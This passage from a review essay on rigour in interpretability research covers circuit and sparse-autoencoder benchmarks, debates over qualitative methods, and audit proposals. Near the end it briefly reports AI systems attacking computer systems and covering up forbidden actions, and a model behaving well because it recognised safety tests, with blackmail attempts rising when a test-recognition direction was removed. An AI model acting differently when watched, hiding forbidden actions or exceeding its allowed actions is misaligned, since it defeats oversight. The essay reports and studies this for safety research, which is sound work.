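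A circuit with an $f$ of 5.6 favours the right answer 5.6 times as strongly as the model it is supposed to explain. This can happen because some of a model's components make the wrong answer more likely, and a circuit that leaves them out gets a higher CPR. By the same arithmetic as before, the circuits at the top of the leaderboard, which scored 5.6, must have an average CMD of at least 4.6. Random rankings had a CMD of about 0.7 in the shared task, so by this measure the top circuits match the model less closely than random ones do.

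This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. MIB's designers intended CPR for a different purpose. Arad and colleagues suggest using CPR to find components that help the model do well, and CMD to explain everything the model does, including its mistakes. But the leaderboard rewards the first goal, and a reader could easily take it as a ranking of explanations.

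Arora and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point out another. CPR weights all circuit sizes equally, so half of the score depends on circuits that contain at least half of the model. A random ranking scores about 0.25 only because $f$ has to reach 1 once the circuit contains the whole model. They propose a score called compactness, which gives more weight to small circuits and counts only how often a circuit favors the right answer, so exaggerating that preference does not raise the score.

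CMD also gives most of its weight to large circuits. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares two rankings for subject-verb agreement in the model Qwen3-1.7B. One recovered the behaviour with small circuits, while the other needed larger circuits and then overshot. Both CPR and CMD gave the second ranking the better score. The paper proposes a summary that gives more weight to small circuits, along with two tests that remove the circuit from the model. "Kill" measures the damage to performance on the task, and "net" subtracts the average damage to other tasks, so a circuit made of general-purpose components scores badly.

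In a single run on MIB's public test data, Vaidyanathan and colleagues' search method scored better on kill, net and CMD than the circuits Arora and colleagues had released. The CMD result is the most convincing because Vaidyanathan's group didn't design that metric. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also used CMD, and reports that RelP was best on three of the five Llama-3.1 tasks and second on the other two, compared with MIB's original results. The current leading method therefore depends on which score is used.

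### Whether the scores track the mechanism

If planted circuits are a good guide to ordinary networks, methods that do well on InterpBench should also do well on MIB's ordinary models. The shared task's results allow a small comparison on indirect object identification. The CMD column averages the published figures for four language models:

| Method | Planted circuit (1 is perfect) | CMD on ordinary models (0 is perfect) |
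|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, varying activations | 0.81 | 0.020 |
| EAP with average activations | 0.78 | 0.190 |
| EAP with activations from altered prompts | 0.73 | 0.063 |
| EAP-IG, varying inputs | 0.71 | 0.025 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.725 |

The same method ranked first in both columns, and random ranking came last in both, but the order of the other methods changed. EAP with average activations was second on the planted circuit but had the worst CMD of the four real methods. Success on a planted circuit can therefore distinguish a working method from guessing, but on this evidence it isn't a reliable way to choose between working methods.

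The columns also measure different things, since one counts correct connections and the other compares behaviour. The disagreement could therefore come from the scores rather than from how the networks were trained. Testing this requires a faithfulness score on networks with planted circuits, as Geng and colleagues used on ten InterpBench tasks. As with published circuits, they judged the better of two equal-sized circuits to be the one that better reproduced the model's answers.

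When replacement activations came from other prompts, faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in at most 9.3% of pairs that included the planted circuit on any task, and the circuits it wrongly ranked higher were worse by less than half a percentage point on average. When the replacements were zeros, it misranked up to 77% of pairs. On one task, the circuits it wrongly ranked higher matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often than the better circuits did. These results support MIB's use of activations from altered prompts.

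Circuits found by real searches are a harder test of faithfulness scores, because every candidate has already scored well. Geng and colleagues compared circuits from four search methods on ordinary language models, again replacing everything outside each circuit with activations from other prompts, and the worse circuit got the higher faithfulness score in 13–24% of pairs. They argue that this replacement gives the components inside a circuit inputs they would never normally receive, so a circuit can score well by handling those inputs. When they restored some of the original signals, 96 of 100 selected errors disappeared.

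A shared faithfulness score makes results comparable because two teams can no longer get different numbers just by choosing different ablation methods. It doesn't settle what researchers can infer from the score about the mechanism. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, reports several measures separately because a circuit that reproduces the behaviour may still score poorly on overlap with other circuits, ablation tests or practical use.

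*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a proposal for a new competition, argues that InterpBench and MIB are too controlled to reveal much about frontier models. The organisers want a benchmark for the reasoning of the most advanced models. Its tasks would be more relevant, but the true mechanism would be harder to know.

### A battery of practical tasks

SAEs have the same problem, since nobody has a list of a language model's true features. *SAEBench* (2025) instead collects tests with answers that researchers can check. Each has its own score:

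- **Sparse probing** measures how accurately a classifier can identify a property, such as someone's profession, from a few SAE features.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** starts with a separate probe for each profession. Researchers remove the features that matter most to the probe for nurses, for example, and measure how much more this harms that probe than the others.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a probe trained on biased data, in which every doctor might be a man. Researchers remove the features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears.

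Other tests cover reconstruction of the original activations, automatic descriptions of features, and swapping facts about cities. In the first results, Matryoshka SAEs, which build a large set of features around smaller nested sets, did slightly worse than other designs on the usual measures but better on tests of whether features separate related concepts.

TPP and SCR are both tests of this kind, and both did badly in Chanin's 2026 audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Chanin first ran each test five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed. With 50 features removed, the TPP score averaged 0.094, but two SAEs' scores would have to differ by about 0.083 for a single run of each to distinguish them reliably. For sparse probing with five features, the average was 0.800 and the necessary difference was 0.008.

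Chanin then ran the tests on SAEs at many points during training. With 500 features removed, SCR and TPP scores fell as training progressed, so a researcher who trusted these scores would prefer an untrained SAE. He also used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, which let him check how well each SAE had recovered those features. When he removed many features, better SAEs tended to get lower SCR scores.

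The other tests are more reliable but often can't separate similar designs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, three times each. Only seven of 34 measures showed a clear difference between the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, including some versions of SCR and TPP, a different variant scored best with each of the three training seeds. A team that trained each variant only once could publish an improvement that was due to chance.

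The most reliable test was sparse probing on the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues. SAEs did poorly against ordinary probes on those datasets, but the datasets can still be good for ranking SAEs against each other.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs to test AI agents as researchers. An agent is given a concept, such as Portuguese text, and has to find the best match among 131,072 features by writing test sentences and seeing which features respond. The score is the average of three parts: how strongly the chosen feature responds compared with one chosen by experts, how well it separates the concept from similar texts, and how well it steers the model. The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 65.8, while the experts' features scored 85.6. Its features were nearly as good as the experts' at separating texts (92.9 against 98.9) but much worse at steering (30.3 against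 57.8).

The experts' features are a reference point and may not be the best available. In the first part of Tan and colleagues' score, an agent therefore gets more than 100 points if its feature responds more strongly than the experts' choice.

### Consistency across training runs

*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) proposes that researchers train the same SAE several times from different random starting points and report how similar the features are. This test requires neither a planted answer nor a practical task. The paper cites earlier work in which two runs of a standard SAE shared as few as 30% of their features.

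Each feature has a direction in the space of activations. The proposed score pairs every feature from one run with a feature from the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n} \max_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|a_i \cdot a'_{\sigma(i)}|}{\|a_i\| \, \|a'_{\sigma(i)}\|}$$

Here $a_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the first run, $a'_{\sigma(i)}$ is the direction of its partner in the second run, and $n$ is the number of features. A pair with identical directions scores 1, and a perpendicular pair scores 0. If two of three pairs match perfectly and the third pair is 60 degrees apart, the average is (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.83.

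Song and colleagues tested the consistency score on artificial data with 16 known features, three of them active at a time. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of active features, recovered the true feature directions with a similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. Similarity between runs closely followed similarity to the true features, which suggests that researchers could measure consistency instead when they don't know the true features. On activations from a language model, TopK SAEs reached a consistency of about 0.80.

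The artificial test favoured the SAEs because they had exactly the right number of features, and the TopK SAEs also had the right number of active features. Nobody knows these numbers for a language model. SAEs trained with the wrong settings could make the same mistake in every run and still agree with each other.

High consistency still has practical value, because researchers can reuse the labels they wrote for one SAE when they train another. But a low consistency score is more informative about the network than a high one. Some researchers hope that SAEs will recover a single, complete set of features that the model uses. If two runs on the same activations return substantially different sets, at most one can be that set.

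## The case for exploratory and qualitative research

All these reforms depend on researchers knowing what to measure. A falsification criterion needs a precise claim, a benchmark a score, and a comparison of two SAEs an agreed idea of what a feature is. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (March 2024), Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, both then at Anthropic, argued that interpretability researchers often lack these things, and that habits from mature sciences could mislead them. They did not object to measurement where it suits the question, but they wanted researchers to give equal standing to qualitative results, such as what someone notices when reading the texts that activate a feature, and to keep checking their numbers against those results.

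Proponents of exploratory research take the early history of other sciences as their model. Seeing cells under a microscope was a qualitative discovery, and scientists had to make it before they could count white blood cells, which they did decades later.

### Tests need hypotheses

A physicist can design an experiment to choose between general relativity and a rival theory of gravity because there are only a few serious candidates, and it is often easy to find a measurement for which they predict different results. Physicists in the 1800s could not have used such an experiment to find out how the Sun produces its energy, because nobody had thought of nuclear reactions and all the candidate explanations were wrong.

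Olah and Jermyn think interpretability researchers are in a similar position to the physicist puzzling over the Sun. People still dispute whether it makes sense to describe a model in terms of features at all, so the main job is to find out which hypotheses are worth testing. A single number gives too little information to help much with that.

Daniel Tan's *mech interp lacks good paradigms* (2024) makes the same point with a joke. An investigator studying a physical system finds a quantity that increases when the system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. The investigator concludes that it "must be polysemantic", the field's term for a neuron with several unrelated functions. The quantity is evidently entropy. A pre-registered experiment would have confirmed both increases with tiny p-values without helping the investigator understand what the quantity was.

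### What a single number hides

Olah and Jermyn illustrate their distrust of summary statistics with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have nearly the same averages, standard deviations and correlation (about 0.82) but look obviously different when plotted. In one, the points are scattered around a straight line. Another is a smooth curve, and a third is a perfect line with one stray point. In the last, all the points but one have the same horizontal position.

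Researchers in mature fields can rely on summary statistics because they know what the standard ones leave out. Olah and Jermyn say that people in interpretability sometimes define a metric, assert that it corresponds to some interesting property, and then measure it very carefully. They call this "Cargo-Cult Science", after Richard Feynman's essay about work that looks like science but lacks its substance. The error bars show how precisely the researchers measured the metric, but the main doubt is whether it tracks the property.

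Anthropic's team describes a failure of its own. Researchers usually train an SAE with a penalty that grows in proportion to each feature's activity. This reduces the number of features active at once, but it also makes the active ones weaker than they should be. The team tried a penalty based on the tanh function, which levels off. The penalty is 0.76 for an activity of 1 and almost exactly 1 for an activity of 10, so a strong feature is penalised little more than a moderate one. The summary statistics looked very promising, but the researchers later inspected the features themselves and realised that the statistics were misleading.

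Later results support this part of the argument. Automatic description scores often failed to distinguish trained networks from random ones, and circuits that overshoot the model's performance reached the top of the MIB leaderboard. Using more prompts would have made either score more precise, but not better evidence about the mechanism.

But inspecting data by eye can fail in the same way. People who looked at saliency maps were satisfied with them for years, until an experiment with random weights exposed the problem. Inspection is also hard for readers to check, because an SAE can have tens of thousands of features and the researchers choose which ones to show. Olah and Jermyn propose building interactive displays of the data, much as early chemists made their own glassware. They suspect that summary statistics are popular partly because standard charts require a single number, and partly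 because researchers who present standard charts will, at worst, seem to be doing ordinary science.

### The signal of structure

Qualitative researchers need some way to tell a real finding from an illusion. Olah and Jermyn propose the "signal of structure", a pattern in the observations that cannot be an artefact of measurement or have come from another source, and so must reflect something in the object under study, even if nobody understands what. They describe it as an informal counterpart of statistical significance. A significance test compares one chosen hypothesis with a null hypothesis, whereas the signal of structure is a pattern that nobody predicted and that is far too intricate to be noise.

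Their main example is Robert Hooke's 17th-century drawing of cells. A lens can distort an image, but it doesn't produce rows of chambers. They add that the drawing would be convincing even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull specimens without mentioning them.

Cherry-picking is harmless only when the pattern is extremely rich in detail, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a picture has 30 independent details, each of which would fit the pattern by chance half the time. The probability that all 30 fit is about one in a billion, so someone who searched through 1,000 such pictures would have only about a one in a million chance of finding a perfect one. With ten details, the same search would succeed about 62% of the time.

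Rich structure in a result isn't evidence about a network if the structure came from somewhere else. Olah and Jermyn concede that some saliency maps look highly structured but mostly reflect the structure of the original photograph. When several things interact, such as a network and an input, they want researchers to consider every possible source of the structure before attributing it to the network.

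The random-network results show how difficult this is to do by eye. A feature that is active on every occurrence of "dreadful" and on nothing else follows a clean, real pattern. But such features also appear in networks that have learned nothing, because the pattern is already in the text.

The signal of structure therefore holds up well for some kinds of observation and badly for others:

| Observation | Where else the pattern could come from | What it supports without further tests |
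|---|---|---|
| Orderly weights between neurons that detect curves | No obvious source, since no image is involved | Training produced structured connections |
| Animal faces in a DeepDream image made from a photograph of clouds | The photograph, but it has no animals in it | The network's weights contain information about animals |
| A saliency map with a clear outline of a cat | The photograph | Very little about the network |
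| An SAE feature that is active on one word | The text | Very little about what training added |
| An SAE feature that is active on many related words | The text, or the way the researcher grouped the words | Nothing definite until someone compares it with random networks |

Olah and Jermyn chose good examples in the curve detectors and DeepDream, a program that repeatedly alters an image to strengthen a network's activations. Most work on language models now looks more like the last two rows, because researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

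In those cases, researchers can use a computational null to test by experiment what Olah and Jermyn ask them to address by argument. A researcher who finds a striking pattern can rerun the analysis on a randomised copy and look for the same pattern. This doesn't require a metric, a threshold or a hypothesis, so it suits exploratory work too.

### A real pattern that may have meant something else

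Even when the signal of structure holds, it shows only that some structure exists. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) illustrates how much this leaves open. In 2019, Nick Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classification network, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons in a later layer. They interpreted this as superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated things in the same ones, and the circuit became a standard example. If networks are tangled in this way, researchers must untangle them before studying them, which is the purpose of an SAE.

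Cammarata now thinks that he and Olah misread the circuit. If the network were storing the car among the dog neurons, some later neurons should read that combination back out, and he reports that none do. They also published no other circuit of this kind, and he knows of no other example. The signal of structure was right in that the connections were real, but the explanation was mistaken and people generalised too far from it.

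A falsification criterion would have helped here. "If no later neuron reads this combination, we will drop the claim that the network stores cars there" was a possible sentence in 2020, and someone could have run the test. Cherry-picking also does more harm to a general claim than to an existence claim. One drawing of cells is enough to show that cells exist, but one circuit can't show that networks usually pack unrelated things together. (The idea of superposition did get separate support from a 2022 study of toy models.)

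Cammarata's new account, which he labels a working hypothesis, has its own weaknesses. He proposes that when a neuron has apparently unrelated jobs, they are usually offshoots of one original job. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Enough steps like these could connect almost any two things. Cammarata's best defence is that he follows neurons during training and watches the offshoots appear, which is harder to fake than a story made up afterwards. In a stricter test, people would predict the next offshoot, or try to connect the jobs of a real neuron and a made-up one without knowing which was which.

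Cammarata doesn't think a single score matters much, but he gives one because early reviewers "felt unanchored" without it. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons had one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two projects used different models and tools, and the new figure depends on how many weak activations are counted and what qualifies as one function. The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), moves towards formal tests by comparing neurons with random directions in the activations and checking whether written descriptions predict when a neuron is active.

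### Whether the field has a paradigm

Olah and Jermyn's case relies on the claim that interpretability is "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. A paradigm is a shared set of theories, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. In Kuhn's account, researchers who share a paradigm do "normal science", solving puzzles with accepted methods. Unsolved anomalies accumulate until the field enters a crisis, in which researchers question its basic assumptions, and eventually a new paradigm replaces the old one. Tan cites Kuhn's view that research before any paradigm is little more than haphazard fact-gathering.

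Lee Sharkey, who led the review of open problems, rejects the label "pre-paradigmatic". *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability inherited its paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition of modelling the mind with artificial neural networks. The field took its methods from these predecessors, as well as the idea that networks represent things and spread those representations over many neurons. Neuroscientists had long studied neurons by looking for what excites each one most, and had cooled or burned parts of the brain to see what an animal could no longer do. Prominent results are also similar, such as the "Jennifer Aniston" neuron that neuroscientists reported in 2005 and the "Donald Trump" neuron that interpretability researchers reported in 2021.

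Within this paradigm, Sharkey identifies two waves of research. From about 2012 to 2021, many people doubted that networks contained any understandable structure, so finding any was a contribution. That wave ran into trouble over neurons with several apparently unrelated functions. From 2022, researchers turned to superposition and SAEs, and by 2025 they had found new anomalies. Features in a large SAE break down into other features, and nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. Sharkey thinks a second crisis had begun, finally triggered by Google DeepMind's negative SAE results.

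Sharkey disagrees with Olah and Jermyn less than his title suggests. He says the field lacks a definition of a feature, and they start from the same unsettled concept. He also grants that whether a field is pre-paradigmatic is subjective, and that interpretability may well be pre-paradigmatic if it belongs to machine learning rather than neuroscience. One commenter objected that scientists in nearly every field raise or lower something to see what happens. Others preferred to say that the field lacks good paradigms, and Sharkey himself doubted that the question matters much for what researchers should do.

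Showing that a network contains structure was valuable when people doubted it, but hardly anyone doubts it now. Olah and Jermyn expect that in any maturing field, once researchers have found the obvious patterns, they have to tease apart subtler ones. Some questions reach this stage before others. Researchers may not know the right unit for describing a whole language model, but the claim that a particular attention head copies names is already precise enough to test. Exploring open questions makes sense while the field is unsettled, but specific claims like this one should still be tested.

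### Different standards at different stages

Neel Nanda, who has supervised more than 20 papers, gives exploration and hypothesis testing separate stages in a project. After choosing a problem, researchers explore, then test hypotheses to reach an understanding, and finally distil what they found for other people.

The aim of exploration is to gain information quickly. A project might begin with a question as vague as "what changes in a language model when developers train it to chat?" Researchers should run many quick experiments, plot the data in different ways and follow what interests them. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck at this stage because they believe they should already have a hypothesis.

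The understanding stage begins when researchers can write down a claim and say what evidence would count for or against it. The vague question about chat models might become "does the model store a summary of the user's request at the marker that ends the user's turn?" They then have to look for other explanations, bugs and strong baselines. In the distillation stage, they have to convince a sceptic who hasn't seen everything they saw, which Nanda considers a higher bar than convincing themselves. He expects sanity checks, robust statistics and strong baselines at this point, and advises going back a stage if the results turn out messier than they seemed.

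By the end, a project should therefore meet several of the reformers' demands. The move from exploration to understanding is the weak point, because it protects against false findings only if researchers also switch to new data.

### Time limits and proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) sets firmer limits on exploration. Nanda and his colleagues gave up on completely reverse-engineering networks and wanted to work on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. They concluded that researchers easily fool themselves, so they use proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on today's models that measure progress toward a goal researchers can't yet test directly.

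Google DeepMind's team had learned this from their own work on SAEs. For months they had tried to reduce the error with which SAEs reconstruct activations, without knowing what a lower error meant. They felt that this had taught them little about whether SAEs could make networks understandable, and that they learned far more once they tried to use SAEs for something. Olah and Jermyn make the same complaint about unproven metrics, but Anthropic's researchers responded to the tanh failure by looking at the features rather than by finding a task for SAEs.

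The team allows projects that start from curiosity, under three conditions:

- Researchers should begin in a setting that is likely to matter, such as the reasoning or worrying behaviour of a current model. Toy models and GPT-2 small don't qualify automatically, because their quirks may not carry over to newer models.
- They should set a time limit in advance. The team aims for two weeks, though the right length depends on how long experiments take, and recommends extending it no more than once.
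- They should then find a proxy task that validates the insight, or stop.

The team illustrates this with a simplified account of a project it supervised. Two researchers compared a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought, with the base model it came from. They measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token and found that most of the large differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as ones beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. The base model was also decent at correcting itself when they had it continue from "Wait". They guessed that the base model already had this ability and that training had taught the reasoning model when to use it. To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial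 part of the reasoning model's performance.

The hybrid was a real test of an idea that came from looking at data, because it could have failed. A numerical threshold set in advance would have made the test better, since without one the researchers could have called almost any improvement "substantial".

The team accepts choosing the task after the insight, which is fine as long as researchers choose it before they see the results. If they try five tasks and publish only the one that worked, the result has the same selection bias as any other selectively reported finding. A proxy task can also stop measuring progress toward the real goal. The team's example is a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now", which would pass a test made of such cases but miss strategic deception.

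*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the whole approach may not favor the research that produces the most understanding. It argues that interpretability methods require extra resources and still have to compete with methods that never look inside the model, so the research that survives is whatever outperformed those methods.

This is a fair worry about how a field allocates effort, and it resembles Marks's complaint about SAEs, but it misses part of the proposal. Google DeepMind's team considers comparison with baselines crucial for a new method, but the proxy task for a new insight can simply be a prediction that might turn out false. One of the team's favourite examples is a game in which investigators try to discover a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. Investigators can pass that kind of test only by understanding the model in some sense.

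### Longer exploration at Anthropic

Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, told the DeepMind team that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. He takes an interesting question and tries things until he works out what is going on. In one project he supervised, researchers spent a month or two on "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chat model plays. They eventually found that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to measure how much the model was acting as the Assistant. They could ask a testable question only after that, such as whether fixing the model at a high value on this direction makes it harder to jailbreak. A two-week limit might have ended the project before they found anything.

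Google DeepMind's team accepts this as a justified exception because Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement about what to pursue and often gets to study new models before anyone else, so it is likely to find something. The team doubts that the exception applies to many of its readers. This is reasonable advice about how to spend time, but it gives outsiders no way to judge a particular result, because they can't examine the group's judgement or its unreleased models.

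Over the year to December 2026, Anthropic's priorities moved closer to Google DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the interpretability team historically focused on a long-term plan to explain the mechanisms of neural networks completely. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Another is the need to find and publicly explain the causes of a series of incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

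The team still does qualitative work. For one of its newer methods, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. An investigator can then read the descriptions, which makes this one of the most qualitative methods in interpretability. But the training directly rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a plausible description could still be wrong. Lindsey writes that tools of this kind are becoming the basis of deployed monitors, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

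### When exploration ends and how to word its results

The main participants all accept both exploration and testing. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory studies from their reporting requirements. Olah and Jermyn accept significance tests for narrow hypotheses, hope that researchers pre-register them, and admit that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research. Google DeepMind's team names falsification as a source of rigour.

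Supporters of exploratory research differ over when exploration has to stop. Olah and Jermyn tie it to the maturity of the field, which could take decades to reach. Nanda's exploration stage ends when there is a hypothesis to test, and Google DeepMind's team adds a deadline. A deadline keeps researchers from wasting months, but it does little for readers, because two weeks is enough time to try hundreds of analyses and keep the best one. Readers would be better protected by a rule that any claim about a mechanism must pass a test on data that played no part in suggesting it. Researchers could then explore for as long as they like.

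The other dispute is about wording. By Olah and Jermyn's definition, a striking pattern justifies the statement "there is some structure here that we don't understand." Papers usually claim more than that, as the car circuit shows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are more careful in their audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. They present these findings as case studies and check them with independent methods, so readers know not to treat them as an estimate of how often this happens.

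The wording matters most when a company uses interpretability to explain its own model's behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic's safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This suggests that the model had behaved well because it recognised the tests, but Google DeepMind warns in its account of the work that an intervention can also change behaviour through side effects. It reports that several other steering directions stopped the model from saying that it was in a test without leading it to attempt blackmail, one of the misaligned behaviours.

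The team can report without qualification that subtracting this direction raised the rate from 0% to about 8%. The claim that the model behaved well because it recognised the test is causal, so it needs at least a comparison with unrelated directions of equal strength. The team found the effect because someone wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in ordinary use, and pre-registration would not have produced that idea. But once the team had the idea, it could have specified the comparison, and the result that would count against the idea, before running the next experiment.

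## Reviewing, replication and automated checking

If a team doesn't run such a comparison, peer reviewers normally have to notice. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that peer review isn't enough. They begin with two peer-reviewed papers that gave different explanations of the same kind of network, and a third that found both partly right.

### Two explanations of one network

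A permutation is a rearrangement of objects, and five objects have 120 of them. The network receives two of these permutations, *a* and *b*, and has to output *ab*, the single permutation equivalent to doing one after the other. The network has only one hidden layer, so researchers can hope to explain it completely.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. A grid of numbers can represent each permutation in such a way that multiplying two grids gives the grid for the combined permutation. On this account, the network works in three steps:

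1. It looks up the matrices for *a* and *b*.
2. It multiplies them to get the matrix for *ab*.
3. For each candidate answer *c*, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes *c* and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum is the candidate's score.

With the simplest matrices, made of 0s and 1s, the sum counts how many objects end up where they started. All five do so only if *c* is the right answer. Chughtai and colleagues found that scores of this kind explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs. They also reported finding the lookup tables in the weights and the matrix products in the activations.

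Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design and concluded that they sort permutations into sets called cosets. One coset, for example, contains every permutation that moves object 1 to place 5. To test whether the answer belongs to this coset, a neuron adds two numbers. The first depends on where one permutation sends object 1, and the second depends on which place the other permutation moves to place 5. If the two places match, object 1 ends up in place 5 and the numbers cancel. If the total is positive, the neuron activates and rules that coset out. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of object and place, are enough to identify the answer.

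Most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits the coset account equally well. If the network works with cosets, a candidate's score depends on how many objects it puts in the same places as *ab* does. With the simplest matrices, the diagonal sum equals that number, so the scores can't show which method the network uses. Stander and colleagues could not replicate the lookup tables or the matrix products, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number.

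They also ran an experiment whose result only their account predicted. The network's neurons normally turn negative totals into zero, which throws away half of the mismatches. When they replaced this step with the absolute value, so that negative totals counted too, the error fell from about two in a million to less than one in a trillion.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues had both described individual neurons correctly but hadn't explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai's team had treated the multiplication step as a black box, and Stander's team hadn't said which of many possible numbers the neurons use. In the combined explanation, the matrices permute a small set of vectors, and each neuron measures those vectors along one direction. Such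 a neuron has both properties that the earlier teams noticed.

The two sides of the conflict lacked a test that could decide between them. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, the results still supported that explanation, so interventions of this kind could not settle the matter. Lan and colleagues blame the conflict on inconsistent methods, but that isn't quite right, because Stander and colleagues had deliberately copied the first team's set-up.

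Wu and colleagues therefore turned each explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network. Trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations gives the exact accuracy, but a program based on a good explanation can skip most of that work. The program based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time it takes to try every pair. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, many of which turned out to work differently from the explanation. The program based on the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network. Wu and colleagues consider a high guarantee strong evidence for an explanation, but a failure only weak evidence against it, because the program may be too pessimistic a translation of a decent explanation.

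### Reviewing after publication

The dispute lasted about 20 months. Lan and colleagues want critiques, failed replications and partial results to have a permanent home, because researchers now scatter them across forum comments, chat servers and social media. In one forum comment, for example, a researcher retested the indirect object circuit with a different method and found that it recovered only a fraction of the original gap between the names. Lan and colleagues published their proposal at ACL, a language research conference, in July 2026. It has three components:

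- A reviewing platform stays open after a paper appears. Researchers can question a single plot, post a replication or take over somebody's unfinished experiment, and their profiles record what they contributed.
- Users turn recurring advice into guidelines. Each proposed guideline has its own page, where people argue for and against it with links to experiments, and later evidence can change it.
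- Software tracks what each claim depends on. If an assumption turns out to be false, the system marks the claims that rely on it as doubtful and alerts the people who follow them.

An imaginary medical study shows what an audit would involve. A model reads short descriptions of patients and flags possible heart attacks as urgent, and researchers use activation patching to find the components responsible. The auditors check the prompts, rerun the main experiments and get similar results. But the researchers measured only the probability of the label "urgent", which can rise because the patch made unrelated words less likely, even if the model's preference for "urgent" over "non-urgent" hasn't changed. The auditors send the study back because, when they measure the gap between the two labels, several of the supposedly important components have no effect or a negative one.

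A platform could have publicised the failed replication in the permutation dispute sooner. It's less clear that this would have settled the dispute, which took new mathematics and a new kind of test. Dependency tracking is also limited, because software can't trace an assumption that nobody recorded, such as the unstated belief that SAE features can't be broken down further.

### Models from other fields

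Lan and colleagues cite precedents from biology, medicine and software engineering. MIAME, from 2001, lists the minimum information biologists should report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once, so that others can interpret and repeat it. GRADE is a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence. High Integrity C++ is a set of rules for writing reliable software in products such as cars and aircraft. Interpretability would need both a reporting standard like MIAME and a rating system like GRADE, because a team can report every detail of a circuit study that deserves little confidence.

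Lan and colleagues want their guidelines to be "guides, not doctrines", and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They think an audit should be one consideration among many, and that passing one makes a study more trustworthy but does not prove its findings.

Their own prototype illustrates the danger because it checks only what an explanation of a circuit says. It asks a language model whether the text contains evidence on ten points, such as necessity and comparison with nulls. An explanation that falsely reported a necessity test would get the same mark as one that reported a real test. A toy explanation of an indirect object circuit passed on eight points and failed on stability across random seeds and on ties in the search.

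A shorter checklist appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2026. Michal Moshkovitz, Suraj Srinivas and colleagues, in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, propose five questions about any paper that offers a way to explain AI models:

1. Does it define precisely what it is trying to explain, and for whom?
2. Could an experiment refute its main claim?
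3. Does it test whether the explanation matches the model's behaviour, using a test that suits its goal?
4. Does it describe a concrete use in the real world?
5. Does it test the explanation with people, in the setting where they would use it?

In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 15 said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues think such checks have to start from a clear goal. They concede that perhaps no paper meets all five criteria. They accept automated tests in place of a user study if somebody has shown that those tests predict how well people do on the task.

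They criticize methods presented as useful to somebody, and exempt research on a model's internals done for scientific understanding. That exemption could cover most circuit studies. The first three questions would still suit those studies. The second is a weaker form of a falsification criterion, because it only requires that a refuting experiment exist.

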